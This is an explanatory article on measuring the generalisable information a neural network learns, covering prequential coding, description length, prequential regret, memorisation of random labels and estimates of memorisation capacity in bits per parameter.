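# Measuring how much generalisable information a neural network absorbs from data

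## What does it mean to count learning in bits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training on labelled data changes the weights until the network predicts the labels well. The trained weights contain both patterns that help on new examples and memorised labels from the training set. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to measure these patterns in bits without counting the memorised labels. They have used these measures to compare datasets, rank pretrained models and study what networks forget. Most of the measures build on prequential coding, a technique from the 1980s based on an older equivalence between predicting data and compressing it.

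### Prediction as compression

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes outputs ten probabilities for each photograph, which add up to one. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the photographs and the network, but only the sender has the correct labels and wants to transmit them to the receiver. Without the network, the sender treats the ten labels as equally likely, so each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to send. With the network, the sender can use fewer bits on average by giving short codewords to probable labels and long ones to improbable labels.

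There is a limit to how short the codewords can be. The receiver can split a stream of digits into codewords only if no codeword is the beginning of another. Using the codeword 0 therefore rules out every longer codeword that starts with 0, which is half of them. A two-digit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of ℓ digits uses up a share of 2^−ℓ. These shares cannot add up to more than one, a rule called Kraft's inequality. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one either, so the sender can give a label of probability p a share p of the codewords, which means a codeword of −log₂ p bits. If the labels occur with the stated probabilities, no other code has a shorter average length.

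The quantity −log₂ p is the codelength of the label. A label to which the network gave probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode. At probability 0.99 it takes about 0.014 bits, and at 0.001 almost 10 bits, so a confident mistake adds many bits. Real codewords have a whole number of digits, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole sequence as one unit, comes close to the ideal fractional lengths. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) state that the overhead is at most one bit for an entire dataset, and like most authors they ignore it. Natural logarithms give the codelength in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits.

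The cross-entropy loss, which standard classifier training minimises, is a codelength. It equals minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Lowering the average loss on 50,000 ten-class labels from 3.32 bits to 0.5 bits shortens the message that encodes them from 166,000 bits to 25,000.

However, the short message is useful only to a receiver who already has the trained network, and that network learned its weights from the labels the receiver lacks. A complete count must therefore include the number of bits needed to send the network as well.

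### Shortest programs and two-part codes

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the most general measure of how much information an object contains. This measure, called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. Grünwald illustrates the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly does little more than quote the sequence in full. The third has no visible order except that zeros are about four times as common as ones, but that imbalance alone shortens its description to roughly 7,200 bits.

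Most sequences of coin tosses cannot be compressed much because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n sequences of n tosses but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one sequence in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

The choice of programming language matters little for long sequences, because the shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every input. The length of any program that prints the data is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity, but in general there is no way to know how far that bound is above the true value.

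Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which he introduced in 1978, scales the idea down to something computable. Instead of all programs, the statistician considers a restricted family of hypotheses and prefers the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. In its original form the description is a two-part code:

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. Fitting a curve to scattered points shows the trade-off between them. A high-degree polynomial can pass through every point, which makes L(D | H) tiny, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to write down but leaves large deviations to encode. The sum L(H) + L(D | H) is usually smallest for a curve of moderate degree that misses most points by a little.

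Once the hypothesis supplies probabilities, they determine L(D | H), the codelength of the data, but no comparable rule determines L(H). Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another, which could make the choice of hypothesis arbitrary. If the hypothesis has real-valued coefficients, the sender must also decide how precisely to write them, because writing them exactly would take infinitely many digits.

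The two-part code works very badly for neural networks. In Blier and Ollivier's example, a network with one million weights, each stored in the usual 32 bits, takes 32 million bits to send. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, take 166,000 bits to send without any network. Even perfect predictions could save no more than those 166,000 bits, about half of one per cent of the bits needed to send the weights.

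Storing the weights more cleverly helps, but not enough. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of weights, trained from a random start on only a few data points. The network must have a very short description, because anyone could rebuild it from the random seed, the data points and the training recipe. But its weights show none of the regularities that storage methods exploit. Few of them are zero, and they can be rounded only so far before the outputs change. Descriptions that start from the weights therefore grow with the size of the network, however little it has learned. The example suggests describing the training instead and letting the receiver rebuild the weights.

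### Prequential coding step by step

The name contracts "predictive sequential". The statistician A. P. Dawid set out the prequential approach in 1984, and in the same year Rissanen first used codes of this kind within the minimum description length programme. For a neural network the procedure goes as follows. Sender and receiver both hold the inputs. They agree beforehand on the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure with all its settings, and a random seed, so that any random choices during training come out the same on both sides. Then, for each example in turn:

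1. Both run their copy of the network on the next input and obtain the same probabilities.
2. The sender encodes the true label with those probabilities, at a cost of −log₂ p bits.
3. The receiver, who has the same probabilities, decodes the label.
4. Both train on the example, which they now share, and end up with identical networks again.

Here is a small case with invented numbers. A network has to choose among four classes, and the sender transmits four labels.

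| Label | Labels already used for training | Probability given to the true label | Cost (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 4.64 |

The untrained network spreads its probability evenly, so the opening label costs the full 2 bits. Costs then fall, with a small setback at label 3, which happened to be a harder case. A code without learning would have taken 8 bits. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.04, and −log₂ 0.04 is again 4.64, so the chain of predictions amounts to a single probability for the whole sequence of labels. In general, for n examples with inputs x and labels y, and with θᵢ₋₁ for the weights after training on the first i−1 examples:

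prequential codelength = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

If each label's codelength is drawn as a bar of width one, in order of transmission, the total codelength is the area of the bars. The prequential codelength is therefore the area under the learning curve, provided that the curve shows the loss on each example before the network has trained on it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress this condition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which makes the losses in effect test losses, even though every example comes from the training set. Memorising label 2 lowers the total only if it improves the prediction of label 3 or 4. Training software typically records these losses during a single pass through the data, so the codelength requires no extra run. If training makes several passes, only the loss from the first encounter with each example counts.

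The area under the loss curve also reflects how fast a network learns, which a final test score does not. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) superimposed three handwritten digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and took the label from the red digit alone. Some networks received only the red channel, and others received all three. After 100,000 examples, the best networks of each kind performed so similarly on held-out images that the scores gave no clear reason to prefer any of them. But the codelength for the red-only network was about 300 nats shorter, because the distracting digits had added hundreds of nats to the other networks' codelengths during roughly the first 2,000 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this difference in learning speed to define simplicity, calling a model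 simple if a learner acquires it from few samples.

The scheme penalises overconfident predictions. Grünwald gives the example of a forecaster who predicts coin flips from past frequencies alone. After two zeros, the forecaster assigns probability 0 to a one, so if a one comes next, its codelength is infinite. If the forecaster starts as though they had already seen a zero and a one, that probability rises to 1/4 and the codelength falls to 2 bits. Large networks make a similar but less extreme mistake when they overfit their first few examples.

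After the last label, the receiver performs the last update and has exactly the sender's trained network, though the sender never transmitted any weights. If the network in the example had a million 32-bit weights, 4.64 bits of labels, together with the prior agreement, would have determined all 32 million bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as a way to transmit a trained model by sending labels instead of what may be billions of bits of weights. The agreement also takes some bits to specify, but the architecture, the recipe and the seed fit into a short program whose length does not grow with the data.

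### How far networks compress their labels

To answer the open question of whether this works on real networks, Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The figures below are in kilobits, with each model's accuracy on test images beside them.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
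| Uniform, no learning | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The three two-part rows are lower bounds, because Blier and Ollivier took them from other researchers' networks and counted only the bits for the weights, not the labels. The omission matters most for the random-subspace code, in which training adjusts only a few hundred or a few thousand coordinates and a shared seed generates everything else. Including the labels would make its 9.28 kilobits on MNIST less competitive, since the network misclassifies a tenth of the test digits and each error needs at least one more bit. If it errs as often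 on the training images, that adds at least 6 kilobits.

The variational code describes each weight as a bell curve, which amounts to sending it at limited precision, and training minimises the combined length of the encoded weights and labels. Blier and Ollivier report its MNIST result as both 22.2 and 24.1 kilobits, and their accuracy figures are also inconsistent, but the codes rank the same either way. The prequential code was less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 without learning.

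On CIFAR-10 the prequential code saved about 120,000 bits, a saving too large to be luck. Blier and Ollivier apply the counting argument about short programs to labels and prove that, if the labels were uniformly random, the chance that any code at all saves more than δ + 1 bits would be at most 2^−δ.

The result surprised its authors, because the variational method explicitly minimises codelength and ordinary training does not. Theory also gave no reason to expect the prequential code to be shorter. Under strong assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, which exceeds the minimum needed to encode the labels by (d/2) log₂ n bits for a model with d parameters and n examples. For a million weights and 50,000 labels, this excess would be 7.8 million bits, so the formula does not describe deep networks, which satisfy none of the assumptions.

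Blier and Ollivier attribute the success of the prequential code to generalisation. At every stage, the better the network can already predict the upcoming labels, the shorter the code, and the sender can use the best training methods available, including regularisation and early stopping. The variational code, by contrast, did best with small networks that predicted rather poorly. Blier and Ollivier did not settle why it did so badly even by its own measure. They suspected imperfect optimisation or an overly crude family of bell curves, and acknowledged that exact Bayesian coding might itself be inefficient here.

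In these experiments, the best CIFAR-10 network overfitted so badly at the start that its prequential code was longer in total than the uniform code until it had encoded 5,000 labels, although it was using fewer bits per label after about 1,000. Letting the sender switch between several models, and transmit which one was in use, reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier had saved computation by retraining only at certain points and coding the labels in blocks. Bornschein and colleagues later trained continuously, replaying earlier examples, and reached 22.1 k-nats (about 32 kilobits) on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 k-nats (about 3 kilobits) on MNIST.

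The labels were the same in both studies, but the codelengths fell by a quarter or more. A prequential codelength therefore depends on both the dataset and the learner, and it gives only an upper bound for the dataset alone.

### One code for model and data

The prequential codelength still does not measure what the network has learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* that it is a one-part code, which covers the model and the data together, so the model's length can't be read from it directly. A two-part code sends the weights first and then the labels, so the boundary between them is visible. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the prequential message encodes only labels, yet the receiver ends up with all the weights.

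The total codelength can grow without limit even when the network learns nothing. Qiu and colleagues split its expected value into two sums. One is the entropy of the data, the randomness that remains even for a perfect predictor. The other is the gap between the network's predictions and the true probabilities, added up over training. If a fair coin decides each label and the network starts at even odds, the gap is zero and the network learns nothing, but each label still adds one bit to the codelength.

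We therefore have to subtract something from the total before counting the rest as learning. Prequential regret subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same labels using the final network. But a network that has memorised its training labels predicts them almost perfectly, so almost nothing is subtracted, and the bits used to encode random noise in the labels are counted as learning.

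## Why should memorised labels not count?

Prequential regret follows from a short derivation. Write M for the trained network, D for the training labels and K for Kolmogorov complexity, and suppose that everyone already has the inputs, the initial weights and the training recipe. Describing M and D together takes about as many bits as describing M first and then D with the help of M. Rearranging that equality gives the length of the model alone:

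K(M) = K(M, D) − K(D | M)

Rerunning the training on the labels yields M, so K(M, D) is no larger than K(D), and the prequential codelength is a computable substitute for it. The term K(D | M) is the number of bits that the labels still take once the network is available. Its substitute is their codelength under the final network, whose weights are θₙ. The estimate is then the prequential regret:

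K(M) ≈ prequential codelength − Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₙ)

Both substitutes are upper bounds, but the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound and can even be negative. Yang and colleagues found negative regret in three of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Regularisation was so strong in those three that they misclassified more than three quarters of their training images.

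### An example with random labels

Suppose someone assigns one of ten classes at random to each of 1,000 photographs. Earlier labels don't help predict later ones, so no learner can do better on average than giving each class a probability of one in ten, and the prequential codelength is about 1,000 × log₂ 10, or 3,322 bits. A large network then trains on the labelled photographs repeatedly, until it gives every assigned label a probability of 0.999. Under this final network, all 1,000 labels take 1.4 bits, so the regret is about 3,320 bits.

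The table compares this network with two others. All the numbers are invented.

| Training labels | Training | Prequential codelength (bits) | Codelength under final network (bits) | Regret (bits) | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Complete | 1,200 | 150 | 1,050 | 85% |
| Random | Stopped before any memorising | 3,322 | 3,322 | 0 | 10% |
| Random | Continued until all memorised | 3,322 | 1.4 | 3,320 | 10% |

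The two networks with random labels are equally useless on new photographs, but their regrets differ by 3,320 bits. The network that memorised its labels also has three times the regret of the one that learned the task.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse, because it increases the regret even though the predictions are poorer. Suppose that the network, after memorising some random labels, gives 90% to one class for each new photograph and divides the rest evenly. Each new label then takes 5.9 bits to encode on average. The prequential codelength rises to about 5,860 bits, and the regret rises with it.

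However, 3,320 bits is about right as an estimate of K(M). Running the network on the photographs recovers the 1,000 random labels, which have no shorter description, so the weights must contain roughly that many bits. Yang and colleagues also prove that, on average, regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, provided that the weights leave enough uncertainty about which labels produced them. Strong memorising violates this condition, but in the example the bound can then fail by at most 1.4 bits, the amount still needed to encode the labels. The mistake is to treat everything in the weights as knowledge of the task, which Xiao Zhang and colleagues call a "fundamental defect" of the estimate.

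### Random labels in practice

Standard networks do memorise in this way. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several common image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, using the same training settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard methods of limiting overfitting.

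| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
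| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit images of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on test images, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Dropout and weight decay together lowered the training accuracy only to 91.18%. Regularisation did sometimes prevent memorising, as when the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

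For CIFAR-10, these results imply that regret would wrongly rank a network that memorised random labels above one trained on the true labels. A network that fits all 50,000 random labels has a regret of about 166,000 bits. A network trained on the true labels cannot have a regret above its prequential codelength, which was 45,300 bits for the network that Blier and Ollivier used.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also replaced only a fraction of the labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily as that fraction grew, reaching 90% when all labels were random. A single set of weights can therefore hold both the pattern in the correct labels and a record of the wrong ones, so excluding the networks that memorise and measuring the rest would not be enough.

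*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not form a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data. An architecture's flexibility therefore reveals little about what a particular trained network has learned. The experiments also do not show how many bits each weight can hold, which must be measured separately.

Memorised labels influence predictions on new images, but arbitrarily. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that a memorising network's predictions on test images depend on its initial weights. It also found that memorised examples interact, even when the images are random pixels, so a network does not store each label in a separate place. No one could separate the memorised part by finding and deleting the weights that store it.

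### What a fresh sample leaves unexplained

Xiao Zhang and colleagues propose to subtract the memorised part with the help of a very large fresh sample, D*, which comes from the same task but contains none of the training examples. Someone who knew D* could work out much of what M contains. The part that they could not work out has length K(M | D*), so the generalisable information is

K(M) − K(M | D*)

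In the example with random labels, D* consists of new photographs with new random labels, which contain no information about the 1,000 old ones. K(M | D*) is therefore still about 3,320 bits, and K(M) − K(M | D*) is zero. For the network trained on true labels, D* shows what each class looks like, which is most of the information in M. If K(M) were 1,050 bits and K(M | D*) were 250 bits, the network would hold 800 bits of generalisable information.

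Xiao Zhang and colleagues call the part that remains unknown "noise", meaning "patterns that only exist in one particular sample". Noise includes more than wrong labels. If a learner estimates the bias of a fair coin from 100 tosses and 53 come up heads, it stores 0.53. A very large D* gives 0.50, so the difference of 0.03 is noise, even though every toss was recorded correctly. Wrong labels are not noise if the mistake recurs in D*. For example, if annotators regularly label wolves as huskies, that mistake counts as part of the task.

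Nobody can compute this difference exactly, but exchanging M and D* leaves it unchanged, apart from a small correction:

K(M) − K(M | D*) = K(D*) − K(D* | M)

Information Transfer (L_IT) uses two prequential codes to estimate how many bits the network saves in a description of fresh data. When Xiao Zhang and colleagues measured it for networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, it stayed close to zero no matter how many images they used.

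### The case for memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on realistic data a learner that does not memorise makes more errors on new examples, so calling memorised labels "noise" can be misleading. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. The class of birds, for instance, includes many species, photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of others is rare, so a training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations exactly once.

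A training set of n images may contain a photograph of a bird unlike any other in the set. If birds of its kind make up about one in n of all images, another will probably appear among the next n images, and memorising the label will help classify it. If they are far rarer, memorising the label is almost useless. One photograph is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to memorise the useless labels to get the useful ones.

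Feldman turns this into a theorem about singletons, the training examples whose subpopulation appears only once. In his basic model, each singleton that the learner gets wrong raises its expected test error by at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once in n draws, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once.

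Feldman works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are singletons. Getting all the singletons wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the test error. Guessing among ten classes would get a tenth of them right, so the increase would be about 7 points. The best possible learner would have an error of about 15%.

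The argument holds even when some labels are wrong, as long as each label in the training set is more likely to be right than any other. But if a mislabelled photograph resembles many correctly labelled ones, memorising its label is unnecessary and can do harm. Ignoring the singletons also adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far results of this kind apply to more typical datasets.

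Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation in real networks and its effect on test accuracy. They defined a label's memorisation value as how much including its example in the training set raised the chance that the network would classify that example correctly. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equal number of random examples.

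They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Those 888 test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

Some of the effect is an artefact of the datasets. In pairs with an influence above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, although more than 80% of the pairs were below that level. Removing an example also removes everything else the network could have learned from it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of memorising.

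A more direct test is to keep the examples but suppress memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) did this with a regulariser on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few training images for some classes. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes improved only in some cases. This agrees with Feldman's prediction that memorisation matters most where examples are scarce, though the regulariser may also have impeded other kinds of learning.

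### Whether fresh data already counts useful memorising

One possible reply is that Feldman's argument concerns a different kind of memorising. He calls a label memorised if the network could not have predicted it from the other training examples. K(M | D*) measures only what fresh examples would not reveal. A correct label for a rare bird can be memorised in Feldman's sense and still be generalisable information, because other birds of that kind will appear in D*.

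Feldman's own analysis supports this reply. Realistic images almost never recur exactly, so, as he notes, one could change a network's answers on its training images alone and leave its test error basically the same. Memorising helps only if the answer carries over to other members of the subpopulation, a condition he calls coupling, so any benefit must appear on fresh examples.

Suppose that one image in 50,000 shows a certain rare bird, that the training set contained one example, and that this example reduces the bits needed to encode the label of a new image of the bird from 3.3 to 0.5. The memorised label saves 2.8 bits when the bird first appears in D*. Later appearances save little more, because a learner that started without the label has by then seen the bird too. A memorised label for a photograph that resembles nothing in D* adds as much to the regret as the bird's label does,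 but saves nothing on D*.

The reply works less well when D* is small. Xiao Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 coding examples for CIFAR-10. A sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing the rare bird, so on average the measure would register only about a tenth of the 2.8 bits, though it would register common patterns in full. A measure on a limited coding set therefore counts useful memorising but undercounts what the network has learned about the long tail.

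In recent experiments, memorising helped some networks generalise but not others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained networks on images that included rare handwritten characters, then tested them on new images that each combined two of these characters. For one type of network, the test loss was 0.18 without weight decay and 2.87 with weight decay strong enough to prevent memorising. The characters recur in the test images, so a suitable D* would reflect the benefit. Another type of network failed in both cases, with a loss of about 23, so memorising the characters is not always enough for a network to generalise to combinations of them.

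*Memory Dial* (2026), by contrast, found that memorising benchmark questions barely changed a language model's accuracy on unseen ones. Its method increases the pressure on a model to memorise particular questions, and accuracy on those questions rose substantially. For DistilGPT2, a small language model, accuracy on unseen questions from the ARC science benchmark went from 43.6% to 43.1%. Regret would count the stored answers even though they would produce little or no saving on new questions.

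Theorists still disagree about whether useless memorising is avoidable. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) prove that for every learning algorithm there is another that does not memorise and has a comparable generalisation error, by which they mean the gap between training and test error. This result concerns convex optimisation problems, which are much simpler than training a deep network. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats it as a reason not to interpret the necessity of memorising too broadly. However, a model whose predictions do not depend on its training data has almost no gap and may still predict badly. Feldman's claim is about test error itself, so the two results are compatible.

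Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) show in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that even an accurate learner may have to store noise. They define excess memorisation as the information a model contains about its training data minus the information it contains about the underlying distribution. This is close to an average version of K(M | D*), since an unlimited fresh sample would reveal the distribution. In one of their problems, a learner must distinguish cluster points from background points, each with d coordinates. Given a single example from the cluster, any reasonably accurate learner must store on the order of d bits of excess information. With n examples, the minimum falls to roughly d/n bits, and simple algorithms come close to it when n is at most about √d.

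A large K(M | D*) is therefore not in itself a sign of bad training, and forcing it down can raise the test error when data is scarce. But the cluster problem also gives a reason not to count these bits. Two learners can be equally accurate even though the one with fewer examples stores far more about each example, and a measure that included these bits could rank that learner as having learned more.

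## How much can a network memorise?

A measure that counts memorised labels as learning can overstate learning by up to the amount the network can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight) for language models, which learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Other experiments have given figures from 0.5 to 4 bits, which vary mostly because the researchers trained the networks differently and counted different things.

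### Separating the two parts with a reference model

Morris and colleagues divide what a model contains about its training data into two parts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation is information about the process that generated it. To separate them, they use a reference model R, which represents knowledge of that process. With M for the trained model and D for its training data, the definitions are:

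total memorisation = K(D) − K(D | M)

unintended memorisation = K(D | R) − K(D | M, R)

generalisation = total memorisation − unintended memorisation

Total memorisation is the number of bits by which M shortens the description of D. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits by which M shortens that description for someone who already has the reference model R. R therefore has much the same role as the large fresh sample D* in K(M | D*).

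Suppose a training text gives the value of 2^100, which has 31 digits. If M predicts all of them, it saves about 100 bits compared with a code that treats the digits as random. M may have computed the digits rather than memorised them. If R can compute them too, M saves no bits compared with R, and the unintended memorisation is zero.

In practice, Morris and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with codelengths. For K(D | M, R) they encode each example with whichever of the two models gives the shorter code. The unintended memorisation of an example x is then

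max(0, codelength of x under R − codelength of x under M)

and the total for the dataset is the sum over its examples. The calculation needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the training examples, but the result depends heavily on R. If R predicts badly, ordinary knowledge of the language counts as unintended memorisation. If R has memorised some of the same examples, the estimate is too low.

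### Storing random sequences

The right reference is known exactly for random data, because the experimenters chose the distribution. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference is information it has memorised.

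The models were transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. A model stored almost all of a small dataset, but as the dataset grew, the number of stored bits levelled off. This plateau is the model's capacity, and it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits for each. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store any data.

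At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 6.86 million parameters has a capacity of 24.7 million bits, close to the 25 million that Morris and colleagues measured for a model of this size. That is about 3 megabytes, while the weights themselves take up 13.7 megabytes at 16 bits each. At 704 bits per sequence, the model has room for about 35,000 sequences. In the table, the number of stored bits is taken to be the smaller of the capacity and the size of the dataset, which is a good approximation to the measured curves.

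| Sequences in the dataset | Bits in the dataset (millions) | Bits stored (millions) | Bits stored per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 704 |
| 35,000 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 704 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 247 |
| 1,000,000 | 704 | 24.7 | 25 |

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained a similar figure, 3.95 bits per parameter, by training all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random sequences after pretraining it on Wikipedia text. Adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. The models saved less than 0.25 bits on each unseen random sequence, which confirms that they had learned nothing general about the content.

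Training on random data can, however, teach a network to memorise faster. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits and then replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance immediately, but the models memorised the new sequences much faster than they had the old ones. The largest one-layer model memorised some of them after a single presentation. This skill would shorten a prequential code for new sequences only if they recurred, because a model that memorises quickly predicts a sequence better the second time it appears.

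### What happens on text

Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so Morris and colleagues used a larger model, trained on a superset of the data, as the reference. They trained their smaller models on increasing amounts of text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Unintended memorisation first rose with dataset size, as it had for random sequences, but then fell instead of levelling off once the data exceeded the model's capacity. The loss on unseen text had been getting worse but began to improve at about this point, a pattern known as double descent.

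Morris and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's limited capacity. Once it can no longer store every text separately, it does better by storing patterns that many texts share. The texts the model memorised most contained rare words, as one would expect from Feldman's argument about the long tail.

The choice of reference model accounts for some of the fall. A small model trained on a few texts can encode them in fewer bits than the reference model R can. When trained on more texts, it predicts more like a general language model, but one weaker than R. The formula gives zero for every text that R encodes in fewer bits, so the total can fall even if the small model still stores some details of those texts.

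According to the abstract of the 2025 version, "grokking" begins when the network's capacity is full. Grokking is a late jump in which a network that has already memorised its training data starts to generalise. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, reports the same fall in memorisation, but its abstract no longer uses the word "grokking".

Networks can generalise without first using all their capacity to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime, using half of all possible problems. Some models generalised without memorising first, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise all the answers. Only larger models grokked, meaning that they memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye attribute this to the relative speed of memorising and learning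 to divide. They timed how long each model took to learn division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Models generalised at once when memorising was slower, and tended to grok when it was faster. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal predicted the size at which grokking began with a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48% too large.

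The argument that these models had spare capacity uses an estimate of only 0.785 bits per parameter. A higher true capacity would strengthen the argument, because the models would have had even more room to memorise.

### Why a similar test gave 0.785 bits

Song and Ye got their estimate by repeating the capacity test on their own transformers, which had between about 5,500 and 20,700 parameters. They used six model widths, eight dataset sizes and two random seeds, for a total of 96 runs. Each example had four random tokens followed by a label chosen at random from 115, which carried 6.8 bits. For each width, they took the largest amount stored on any dataset, averaged it over the seeds, and fitted a line to these averages against the number of parameters. The slope was 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval from 0.766 to 0.825. Forcing the line through the origin gave a slope of 0.83.

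The result is less than a quarter of the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found. Song and Ye describe their values as what the models achieved under one training procedure, not as an upper bound for the architecture. Several features of that procedure could have lowered the values.

One is regularisation. The test used strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to match the grokking experiments. Both can hinder memorising. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) show how much such settings matter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, where they looked for the narrowest network that could memorise N random facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the width needed grew roughly as N^0.75. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule,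 it grew only as the logarithm of N.

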